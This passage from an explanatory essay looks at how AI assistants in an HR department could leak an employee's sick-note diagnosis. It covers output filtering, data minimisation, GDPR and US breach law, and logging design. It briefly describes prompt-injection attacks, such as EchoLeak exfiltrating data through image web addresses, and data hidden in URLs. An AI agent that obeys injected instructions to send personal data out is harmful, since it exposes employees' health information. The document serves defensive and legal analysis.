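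A filter designed to catch company secrets would look for source code, customer lists, unpublished financial results and passwords. The three emails contain none of these, so it would let all of them through, which would be the right result for the doctor's email only by luck. A filter that blocked every mention of an illness would stop the applicant's email, but it would also stop the doctor's, and Keller would wait longer for her assessment.

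A well-known difficulty with contextual integrity is that it starts from existing norms, which may be bad. If managers at Keller's company have always received diagnoses, a filter trained on old emails would learn to allow this. Nissenbaum's theory does allow us to criticise a norm by asking whether it serves the people involved and the purpose of the setting. HR needs employees to be honest about why they are absent, which is less likely if their managers will read the answer. But a person has to make that argument, because past emails show only what people did.

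### Whether this is only confidentiality

A security engineer might say that none of this is new, because keeping a diagnosis from an applicant is confidentiality, which security teams have protected for decades. US federal law defines confidentiality to include protecting personal privacy. If a company wrote a rule that only HR and the occupational doctor may receive diagnoses, a standard security tool could enforce it.

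This is correct about the tool. The same software would block the email whichever department had asked for it, and both departments would want the same result in the applicant's case.

Privacy and confidentiality can differ over what the manager may see. Confidentiality protects whatever restrictions the organisation has authorised. If the company's policy lets managers see the full absence file, an email containing the diagnosis breaches no restriction and would pass a security audit. Keller, who gave the note to HR to explain her absence, could still reasonably feel that the company had misused it. A confidentiality check takes the policy as given, but a privacy review can conclude that the policy is wrong.

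They also differ over how to judge blocking the referral to the doctor. Blocking it doesn't harm confidentiality, so a security team might count it as a harmless false alarm. For Keller it is a failure, because she wanted the doctor to have the information. FlowSeal had this weakness, since it rarely released records even when the data subject would have agreed.

A good security policy may already reflect all of this, as the engineer could answer, but somebody would have had to write it with the employees' interests in mind, and the argument is only that they should. The word "privacy" is useful mainly because it indicates whose interests the rules should serve.

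### Whether collecting less is better

Many privacy specialists would rather reduce the data an agent can reach than inspect what it sends. Lahjouji and Colaco call data minimisation and purpose limitation the governing principles of data-protection regulation. Under these principles, an organisation should collect, keep and disclose only the data it needs for a stated purpose. An agent that cannot open the sick note cannot leak it through any channel or in any encoding. NIST seems to share this preference, since its privacy baseline includes minimisation and limits on personal data but not output filtering by that name.

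Data minimisation should come before output filtering. An HR department that gives an agent its whole mailbox and relies on a filter has skipped that first step. Minimisation also avoids a drawback of filtering. A filter has to read personal data to protect it, so it becomes one more system that handles sensitive details such as diagnoses.

However, the officer's work involves sick notes, and an assistant barred from seeing them cannot help her with much of it. Once a task requires the note, minimising access offers no further protection, which leaves the question of how much of the note each recipient should receive.

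The two approaches also overlap, because "disclose no more than you need" is itself a rule about what to release. A check that removes the diagnosis from the manager's email but leaves the dates has minimised the disclosure. Shim and colleagues mention systems such as AirGapAgent that similarly redact what an agent exposes to outside services.

### Whether software can judge context

The most serious objection is that no filter can determine what Keller agreed to, why her manager is asking or what her colleagues would consider fair. Shim and colleagues also point out a technical problem: when the agent's own model decides whether a disclosure is appropriate, the attacker can manipulate its judgement, because the model is reading a conversation that the attacker helped to write.

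This objection would probably succeed if a privacy control had to judge every message afresh, but people can settle the common cases in advance. For example, a rule can say that diagnoses may go to the occupational doctor after a recorded referral, dates of absence may go to the employee's manager, and nothing from a sick note may go to anyone else. Software can check each part of that rule against a record. The staff directory identifies the manager, the referral system shows whether Keller agreed, and the label on the note shows where the information came from. None of these depends on what the applicant wrote. SC-7(24) has much the same structure, with rules that an organisation writes beforehand and a documented list of exceptions.

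Such rules are crude. A manager may also be the employee's closest friend and already know about the illness. An employee may agree to a referral and then change her mind before anyone updates the record. When no rule fits, the system can hold the message and ask the officer or Keller herself. This is slow, but it leaves the decision to someone able to make it. How many messages the system holds will depend on how routine the work is. An HR department that sends the same dozen kinds of email every week could cover most of them with rules. The objection still largely applies to a personal assistant that deals with a user's family, landlord and employer on the same afternoon.

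### Who writes the rules, and whose loss counts

In many companies the security team would choose the filter and write its rules, because it already runs the DLP software. It should run the filter, since it understands encodings, web addresses and retries, but it is badly placed to decide who may learn about an employee's depression. A privacy officer should make that decision with someone from HR who knows where sick notes normally go and, preferably, a staff representative. Each exception should have a named owner and a review date, or exceptions will accumulate until the rule has little effect.

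The company would also have to measure different things. Suppose that in one month its agents prepare 100 emails that each contain a diagnosis. Sixty are referrals to an outside doctor, made with the employee's agreement. Thirty go to managers who need only the dates, and ten go to applicants or other outsiders who should receive nothing.

| What the filter blocks | Outsiders who wrongly receive a diagnosis | Managers who wrongly receive one | Referrals blocked |
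|---|---|---|---|
| Company secrets | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Health information leaving the company | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| All health information | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Whatever breaks the rules on recipient and purpose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the rules are right and the records behind them are accurate, so a real filter would do worse. A team that measured only improper transfers out of the company would give the filter in the second row a perfect score, even though 30 managers would have read a diagnosis and 60 employees would be waiting to see a doctor. To catch both problems, the company also has to count improper internal disclosures and legitimate messages that the filter blocked.

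Keeping these records by person as well as by message would help. NIST's privacy baseline includes an account of disclosures and a process for handling complaints. With a log of what the assistant has sent about her, and to whom, Keller could spot a mistake the filters missed.

How cautious the filter should be also depends on whose loss counts. Suppose a classifier estimates that a message has probability p of being improper. Let L be the loss if an improper message is sent, and C the loss if a proper one is blocked. Blocking is better when pL > (1 − p)C, which means when p > C / (C + L).

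Suppose holding up a routine email does the company 1 unit of harm, and leaking a diagnosis would do it 4 units, in time and embarrassment. The company should then block any message with more than a 20% chance of being improper. If it also counts the harm to Keller, and the total comes to 99 units, the threshold falls to 1%. With the same classifier, an email with a 5% chance of being improper would be sent under the first threshold and blocked under the second.

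Counting Keller's loss does not always mean blocking more emails. If the email is a referral she is waiting for, delaying it harms her. If that delay raises the harm of blocking from 1 unit to 20, the threshold rises to about 17%, and the filter should let the email with a 5% risk through. The units are invented, and nobody can measure exactly how much harm disclosing an illness does. But any filter that acts on probabilities has a threshold, and a company that ignores Keller when setting it is in effect treating her loss as zero.

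## What data protection law requires, and how far it allows scanning

An employer in the European Union may not disregard Maria Keller's loss. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires the employer to protect her data in a way that fits the risk to her. If that protection fails, the employer may have to tell a regulator, and sometimes Keller herself. These duties apply only to a "personal data breach", and a company might doubt it has had one if nobody broke into its systems.

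### Whether a leak without a break-in is a breach

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security" that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to" the data. The definition does not mention an intruder, a stolen password or a software fault.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, interprets "personal data breach" broadly. In its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), the EDPB explains that unauthorised processing can include disclosure to people not authorised to receive the data. A security incident can arise from a company's own processing as well as from an outside attack. In one example with no attacker, a stranger tells a company that they have accidentally received a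 customer's data, and the EDPB considers this clear evidence of a confidentiality breach.

A second example, from the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2022), is closer to the HR officer's assistant. An employee copies business data and takes it with him. His job allows him to use the data but not to take it elsewhere. The EDPB treats this as a breach that the company must report to the regulator.

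A personal data breach requires a "breach of security", and the EDPB accepts that every such breach is a security incident. A company could therefore reply that its security worked, because the assistant used only the permissions it had, even if the company misused Keller's data.

Security under the GDPR covers more than access controls. Article 5 requires protection against "unauthorised or unlawful processing", and an assistant that sends a diagnosis to a stranger lacks that protection. Limiting security to access controls would also exclude an email sent to the wrong address, which the EDPB counts as a breach.

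The argument is stronger when the recipient is Keller's manager. If company policy lets managers read the full absence file, sending the diagnosis may still break the GDPR's rule against using more data than necessary, but it is hard to call the disclosure unauthorised. It could still count as a breach under the EDPB's guidelines, which extend unauthorised or unlawful processing to "any other form of processing which violates the GDPR". Read literally, that phrase would make every unlawful disclosure a breach. However, the next paragraph of the guidelines ties breaches to security incidents, so the email to the manager is better described as an infringement than as a breach. The EDPB also notes in a summary of its guidelines that a breach does not necessarily mean the company broke the law.

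A failed injection is not a breach either. *AI in Business Operations*, by the Austrian law firm E+H, takes this view of jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards. Even a successful jailbreak becomes a possible breach only when someone accesses, alters or discloses personal data without authorisation. If a filter stops the email to the applicant, nobody receives the diagnosis. A strict regulator might still treat the assistant's reading of the sick note on a stranger's instructions as unauthorised access, but the risk to Keller would be so low that the company would hardly need to report it.

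Offering the applicant a Tuesday interview would be a breach, because the applicant would learn something about Keller's health from it. The message does not have to name her to meet the definition. The company would probably never discover the breach.

### Two American rules

The United States has no single equivalent of the GDPR, and its breach laws differ in what triggers them. California's general breach law applies to the "unauthorized acquisition of computerized data" that compromises personal information. Personal information here usually means a person's name and one of several listed items, including medical information, when the data are unencrypted.

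The email with Keller's name and diagnosis would fit this definition if she lived in California. An email that said only "staff number 20417, moderate depression" might not, because it lacks a name. The choice of Tuesday would be even harder to fit, because the applicant gets an inference rather than a record. The GDPR covers both, because it protects any information about an identifiable person.

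California also makes an exception when an employee or agent of the business acquires the information in good faith for the business's purposes. The legislature had human agents in mind, but the exception gives a sensible result in the HR case. It covers reading the sick note but stops applying after any further unauthorised disclosure.

The federal health privacy rules known as HIPAA define a breach as the acquisition, access, use or disclosure of protected health information in a way the privacy rules do not permit, if this compromises the information's security or privacy. An organisation must presume that an impermissible disclosure is a breach unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. Because the definition does not require a security failure, a hospital whose agent sent a patient's diagnosis to a stranger would gain little by arguing that nobody broke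 into its systems.

HIPAA would not help Keller even if she worked at the hospital, because it excludes the employment records that a hospital holds as an employer. The same leak could therefore fall under HIPAA for a patient but only under state law for a nurse.

### Duties that bear on what an agent sends

Several articles of the GDPR limit what an agent may send, or determine what happens after it sends something it should not have, although the regulation never mentions output filters.

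| Article | Duty | What it means for the HR assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 5, minimisation | Use only the personal data the purpose needs | Keller's manager gets her dates of absence without the diagnosis |
| 5, confidentiality | Protect data against unauthorised or unlawful processing | The applicant gets nothing from the sick note |
| 25, protection by design and by default | Build these principles into the system, with minimal use as the default | The assistant cannot send health data unless a rule allows it |
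| 32, security | Match the safeguards to the risk to people | The HR mailbox needs stronger checks than a room-booking agent |
| 33, notifying the regulator | Report a breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The employer reports the email to the applicant |
| 34, telling the people affected | Inform them if the breach is likely to put them at high risk | The employer tells Keller |

Articles 25 and 32 let a company take account of cost and the state of the art, so they do not require a perfect filter, or necessarily any filter. An employer that kept the assistant out of the sick notes might comply without one. An employer that gave it the whole mailbox, live web access and no check on what it sent would be in a much weaker position, particularly now that the attacks are well known. Heuking (2026), a German law firm, advised companies in May to treat prompt injection as a concrete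 rather than theoretical security problem.

Data minimisation is the strongest reason to treat output filtering as a privacy control, because it applies whether or not there is an attacker.

### Whether the reporting rules have changed

Under Article 33, a company must report a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. A company that fails to report can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

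The EU is considering looser rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify its digital laws. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council would extend the deadline for reporting a breach to 96 hours and require a report only if the breach is likely to put people at high risk. Each country would have its own entry point for reports, instead of the single EU-level one the European Commission proposed.

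None of this is law yet, so the 72-hour rule and the lower threshold still apply. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) explained on 24 November that negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position.

The higher threshold would matter more for agents than the extra day. Suppose the assistant told the applicant only that Keller was away from 3 to 28 March. Today the employer would probably have to report this, because it reveals something about an identifiable employee to an outsider. Under the Council's text, the employer might not have to. Regulators would receive fewer reports about trivial mistakes, but they would also hear less about small leaks, including the few bits at a time that a narrow channel can carry. The EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor nonetheless backed the breach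 proposals in February 2026, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

A diagnosis sent to a stranger should count as high risk under either version, though a company that follows past examples too closely could miss this. Wyrick Robbins' *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* observes that, in the EDPB's examples, whether companies must inform the people affected seems to depend on the risk of identity theft. Keller's diagnosis alone isn't enough to steal her identity, but the GDPR also lists discrimination, damage to reputation and loss of control over one's data as possible harms, and she could suffer all of these at work.

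### Spain's guidance on agents

The AEPD's guide of February 2026 is the most detailed treatment of agents by a European regulator. The threats it lists include data theft through the web address of an image, the method EchoLeak used.

The guide lists this attack under "unauthorised processing", which covers collecting, using or disclosing data without a legal basis, valid consent or express authorisation. It does not state whether the result is a breach under Article 4(12). Still, the classification is hard to reconcile with the argument that an agent's valid permissions make its disclosures authorised. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* notes that several of the guide's threats need no technical vulnerability, because they only manipulate an agent's normal behaviour.

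A separate threat, "model leakage", needs no unauthorised access. Someone asks a series of innocent questions and puts the answers together. The AEPD lists this under authorised processing and says the answers can reveal, for example, schedules, roles and relationships between users.

The guide's chapter on safeguards lists the filtering of data streams under data minimisation. When an agent's steps involve outsiders, a company can inspect the data passing between those steps and categorise it, remove what is unnecessary or raise an alert. The AEPD suggests using small language models for this, along with patterns that indicate a threat. In the same chapter, it recommends DLP tools to find personal data in unstructured files and to limit model leakage.

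The AEPD, a data protection authority, lists output checks under a privacy principle, which supports treating them as a privacy control. This support is limited, because the AEPD warns that many of its measures serve several purposes, and it expects the same filter to detect both injected instructions and excessive use of data. The AEPD also describes its guide as an introduction and does not assess any particular system in it.

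The AEPD's treatment of Meta's Rule of Two is firmer evidence that it distinguishes the two aims. It adopts the rule as a minimum but calls it a starting point focused on cybersecurity. An agent can satisfy the rule and still use inaccurate data or give a third party more data than that party needs.

The guide also asks for controls that require a user to take an explicit step before an agent sends data to third parties or in bulk. It warns companies against shifting all responsibility to the person who supervises the agent. If the HR officer approved the email to the applicant without reading it properly, her employer would still be accountable for giving the assistant access to sick notes and relying on her to catch its mistakes.

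### The UK and other regulators

*Agentic AI*, a January 2026 report by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is more tentative. It offers "early thoughts" and four scenarios for how agents might develop, and is not formal guidance. Like the AEPD, the ICO holds organisations responsible for the agents they deploy. Its examples of poorly built systems include those with no clear purpose, those connected to databases their tasks do not need, and those with no means to "control the further sharing of information". The last example is close to an agent without an output check.

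The two documents differ most in depth. The ICO says it is unclear who is responsible for what when several companies supply parts of an agent, whereas the AEPD works through the different cases. The ICO promised workshops and an update to its guidance on automated decisions, but that update is not about leaks.

Singapore's framework for agents, also from January 2026, names data theft as a risk, which according to the law firm Ashurst includes cases where an agent fails to recognise sensitive data. Vermorel reports in *AI Agent Regulatory Exposure for Data Teams* that the Dutch authority issued a formal warning in February about OpenClaw, an open-source agent. No European regulator is known to have ruled on a leak caused by prompt injection. Until one does, companies have to apply breach guidelines that the EDPB wrote with lost laptops, ransomware and misdirected email in mind.

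### Who answers for the leak

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Keller's employer is the controller, and the HR officer acts on its behalf. The assistant has no legal role because it is only a tool the employer has chosen.

The company that supplies the assistant is normally a processor, which handles data on the controller's instructions. It can become a controller for anything it does for its own purposes. The AEPD's examples include security and retraining a model on the data. A supplier that kept copies of Keller's emails to improve its own injection detector would therefore need to justify this separately.

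The 72 hours start when the employer becomes "aware" of the breach. The EDPB interprets this as having a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. The employer may investigate briefly first, but it must begin that investigation promptly.

| What the employer learns | Has the clock started? |
|---|---|
| Researchers have published a flaw in the assistant | No, but the employer should check whether anyone used it |
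| The filter blocked an email containing a diagnosis | No, if nothing left; earlier attempts may have succeeded |
| The assistant sent a request to a hostile address, and its contents are unknown | Not yet, but a short investigation should begin at once |
| The officer finds the email to the applicant among her sent messages | Yes |
| The supplier reports that Keller's details left its servers | Yes |

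In the last case, suppose the supplier discovers the leak on Monday morning and tells the employer at noon on Tuesday. The employer then has until noon on Friday. The supplier must report "without undue delay" and may not wait until it has assessed the risk to Keller, because assessing that risk is the employer's job. If the same attack hit several customers, the supplier has to inform each of them. The GDPR does not set a deadline in hours for the supplier's report, so the employer should put one in the contract.

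### What the logs have to show

Copying a diagnosis leaves the original in place, so the theft is harder to notice than the loss of a memory stick. An employer without good logs may never become reasonably certain that data left, in which case the 72-hour notification period never starts.

The GDPR is meant to prevent companies from benefiting by not looking for breaches. A company should have measures that can establish immediately whether a breach has occurred, and the EDPB treats the ability to detect and report a breach as an essential part of security under Article 32. An employer that cannot tell what its assistant sent may therefore fail in its duty to protect personal data, even if it escapes the duty to report a breach.

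A report to the regulator should include the approximate number of people affected. Suppose the HR mailbox contains information about 500 employees. If a log shows that the assistant opened three messages before it contacted the attacker's server, the employer can identify the people in those messages. Without the log, it would have to treat all 500 as possibly affected, or guess. The EDPB allows a company to supply details in stages, but this does not help if nobody recorded them.

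The log therefore needs to include an identifier for each message or file the assistant opened, and show which ones were in its context window each time it sent something. It also needs to record the time, type, destination and filter decision for every outbound action, including requests for pages and images. An identifier for the email that carried the instruction would help the employer find out whether other staff received that email.

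If the data leaks from the supplier's cloud, as in ShadowLeak, the employer's own network will have recorded almost none of this. The employer's legal position hardly changes, because a controller remains responsible when a processor does the work, but it now depends on the supplier for evidence. The contract should give the employer access to records of outbound requests, specify how long the supplier keeps them, and require the supplier to help with an investigation. Without these terms, the employer may learn only that "some customers" were affected and be unable to tell whether Keller's data leaked.

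### Scanning is also processing

A filter that reads Keller's diagnosis to protect it processes her health data. It also processes whatever the HR officer told the assistant, and so produces a record of how the officer works. The EDPB points out that log data can be personal data about the person who started an operation. The AEPD lists the profiling of an agent's users as a threat and specifically mentions employees.

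The AEPD expects legitimate interest, one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using data, to cover the extra security processing an agent requires. To qualify, the processing must be aimed at security, necessary for it and proportionate.

Health data need a further justification, because Article 9 prohibits their use unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one. Employers generally handle sick notes under an exception for obligations in employment law, and they can reasonably argue that checking where the notes go is part of handling them properly. The argument is much weaker for a classifier that searches all agents' messages for signs of illness. It might flag an employee who has never sent HR a sick note but has asked an assistant to find a fertility clinic. The classifier would then reveal something about her that the employer had no reason to know.

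Regulators considered the same problem before agents existed. In a 2017 opinion on data processing at work, the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, accepted that an employer may have a legitimate interest in using data loss prevention (DLP) software to scan outgoing email, but warned that a false alarm can expose an employee's private message. It said employers should tell staff what rules the software applies and warn them before a suspect message goes out so that they can cancel it.

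The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach that year in *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, where an employer had read a worker's private messages on an account he had set up for work. The court found that Romania had failed to protect the worker's privacy, partly because its courts had not properly examined whether he knew the extent of the monitoring in advance or whether the employer could have used a less intrusive method.

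### Whether a scan is necessary and proportionate

A scan is necessary only if nothing less intrusive would achieve the same purpose. The AEPD gives the example of an employer that wants to know whether an employee is on an event's guest list. The employer could download the whole list, but asking the organiser about that one name would be less intrusive. Similarly, if the HR assistant does not need to load outside images, blocking them protects Keller without anyone reading a message. Content scanning is easier to justify for outputs that such rules cannot handle.

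Proportionality compares the benefit with the intrusion that remains. In the earlier example, a company's agents send 100,000 messages a month, ten of which are leaks, and the filter raises about 1,009 alerts. If the company saves the full text of every flagged message for a year, the alert log will contain about 12,000 messages, of which only about 114 are real leaks. The rest are legitimate messages that the filter flagged because they looked sensitive, so the log would be a valuable target for an attacker seeking the company's most private correspondence.

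If the employer sends messages to another company for scanning, that company receives all 100,000 to look for ten leaks. This may still be proportionate, because a processor bound by contract is far less dangerous than an attacker. But the employer has to put a suitable contract in place and tell people that another company receives their data. The data could also leak from that company.

Scanning only agents' output is easier to defend than scanning all staff email, because an assistant has no privacy interest of its own and employees can still write personal messages themselves. This argument weakens as people use assistants for more of their correspondence. If an employee asks an assistant to draft a note to her doctor, the filter scans a private message.

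The GDPR requires an impact assessment for processing that is likely to create a high risk. The AEPD says that using an agent does not always require one, but an employer that combines an agent, sick notes and systematic scanning of staff activity would be unwise to skip it. The assessment is also a good time to ask staff representatives what they would accept.

### Designs that read and keep less

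The AEPD recommends applying data minimisation to each step of a task as well as to the task as a whole. A program that checks an email's grammar does not need the recipient's name, for example, and the program that sends the email needs the name but has no reason to analyse the text. This is awkward for output filters, because a filter must consider both the text and the recipient to decide whether a diagnosis may go to a manager.

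If the sick note carries a label listing its permitted readers, ordinary code can check the recipient against that list and block or release the email without reading its text. Only emails that can't be decided from the labels need to go to a classifier. If the labels are accurate, the employer gets much of the protection while its software reads far fewer emails.

Other designs reduce what the filter reveals or retains, usually in return for something else.

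| Design | How it protects people | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Scan where the data already are | No additional company receives the messages | The employer may have to run a smaller, less accurate model |
| Mask the text in alerts | A reviewer sees "health data, outside recipient" and not the diagnosis | Some cases require opening the original |
| Replace users' names with codes | Logs are harder to use for monitoring staff | Someone must control access to the key |
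| Require two people to unmask an alert | One curious administrator cannot browse | Urgent investigations take longer |
| Delete alert text after a short period | A later intruder finds less | Old leaks become harder to reconstruct |

"Where the data already are" can include a supplier's cloud as well as the employer's own computers. If the assistant runs in that cloud, the supplier already holds the text, so a filter there adds no new recipient. Sending everything to a third company for inspection would add one. The employer would still need to forbid the supplier to use the scanned text for its own purposes.

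Masking in logs has to cover web addresses as well as message text. In an attack like ShadowLeak, the address contains the stolen data, so a log that records every address in full also contains that data. The log can store the domain and the identifiers of the records that were in the context window, and keep the full address encrypted for a few weeks.

The hardest choice is how long to keep records. The AEPD recommends detailed records of what data an agent used and which services received them, but it also wants minimal logs, codes in place of names and strict expiry dates. These aims conflict if the employer keeps a single log. Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak, and the public learned of it only after the fix. A customer that deleted all its records after 30 days could not then have checked for signs of an attack in January.

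The employer can resolve most of this by keeping two logs. One holds only identifiers, times, destinations and decisions, and the employer could keep it for a year. The other holds the text of flagged messages, and the employer deletes each entry within days unless a reviewer finds a real leak. If researchers announced a new flaw in the autumn, the first log would show that the assistant had opened message 4,812 in March and contacted an unfamiliar address a second later. The employer could then look up the message in the HR mailbox, where there is still a reason to keep it, and find that it was Keller's sick note.
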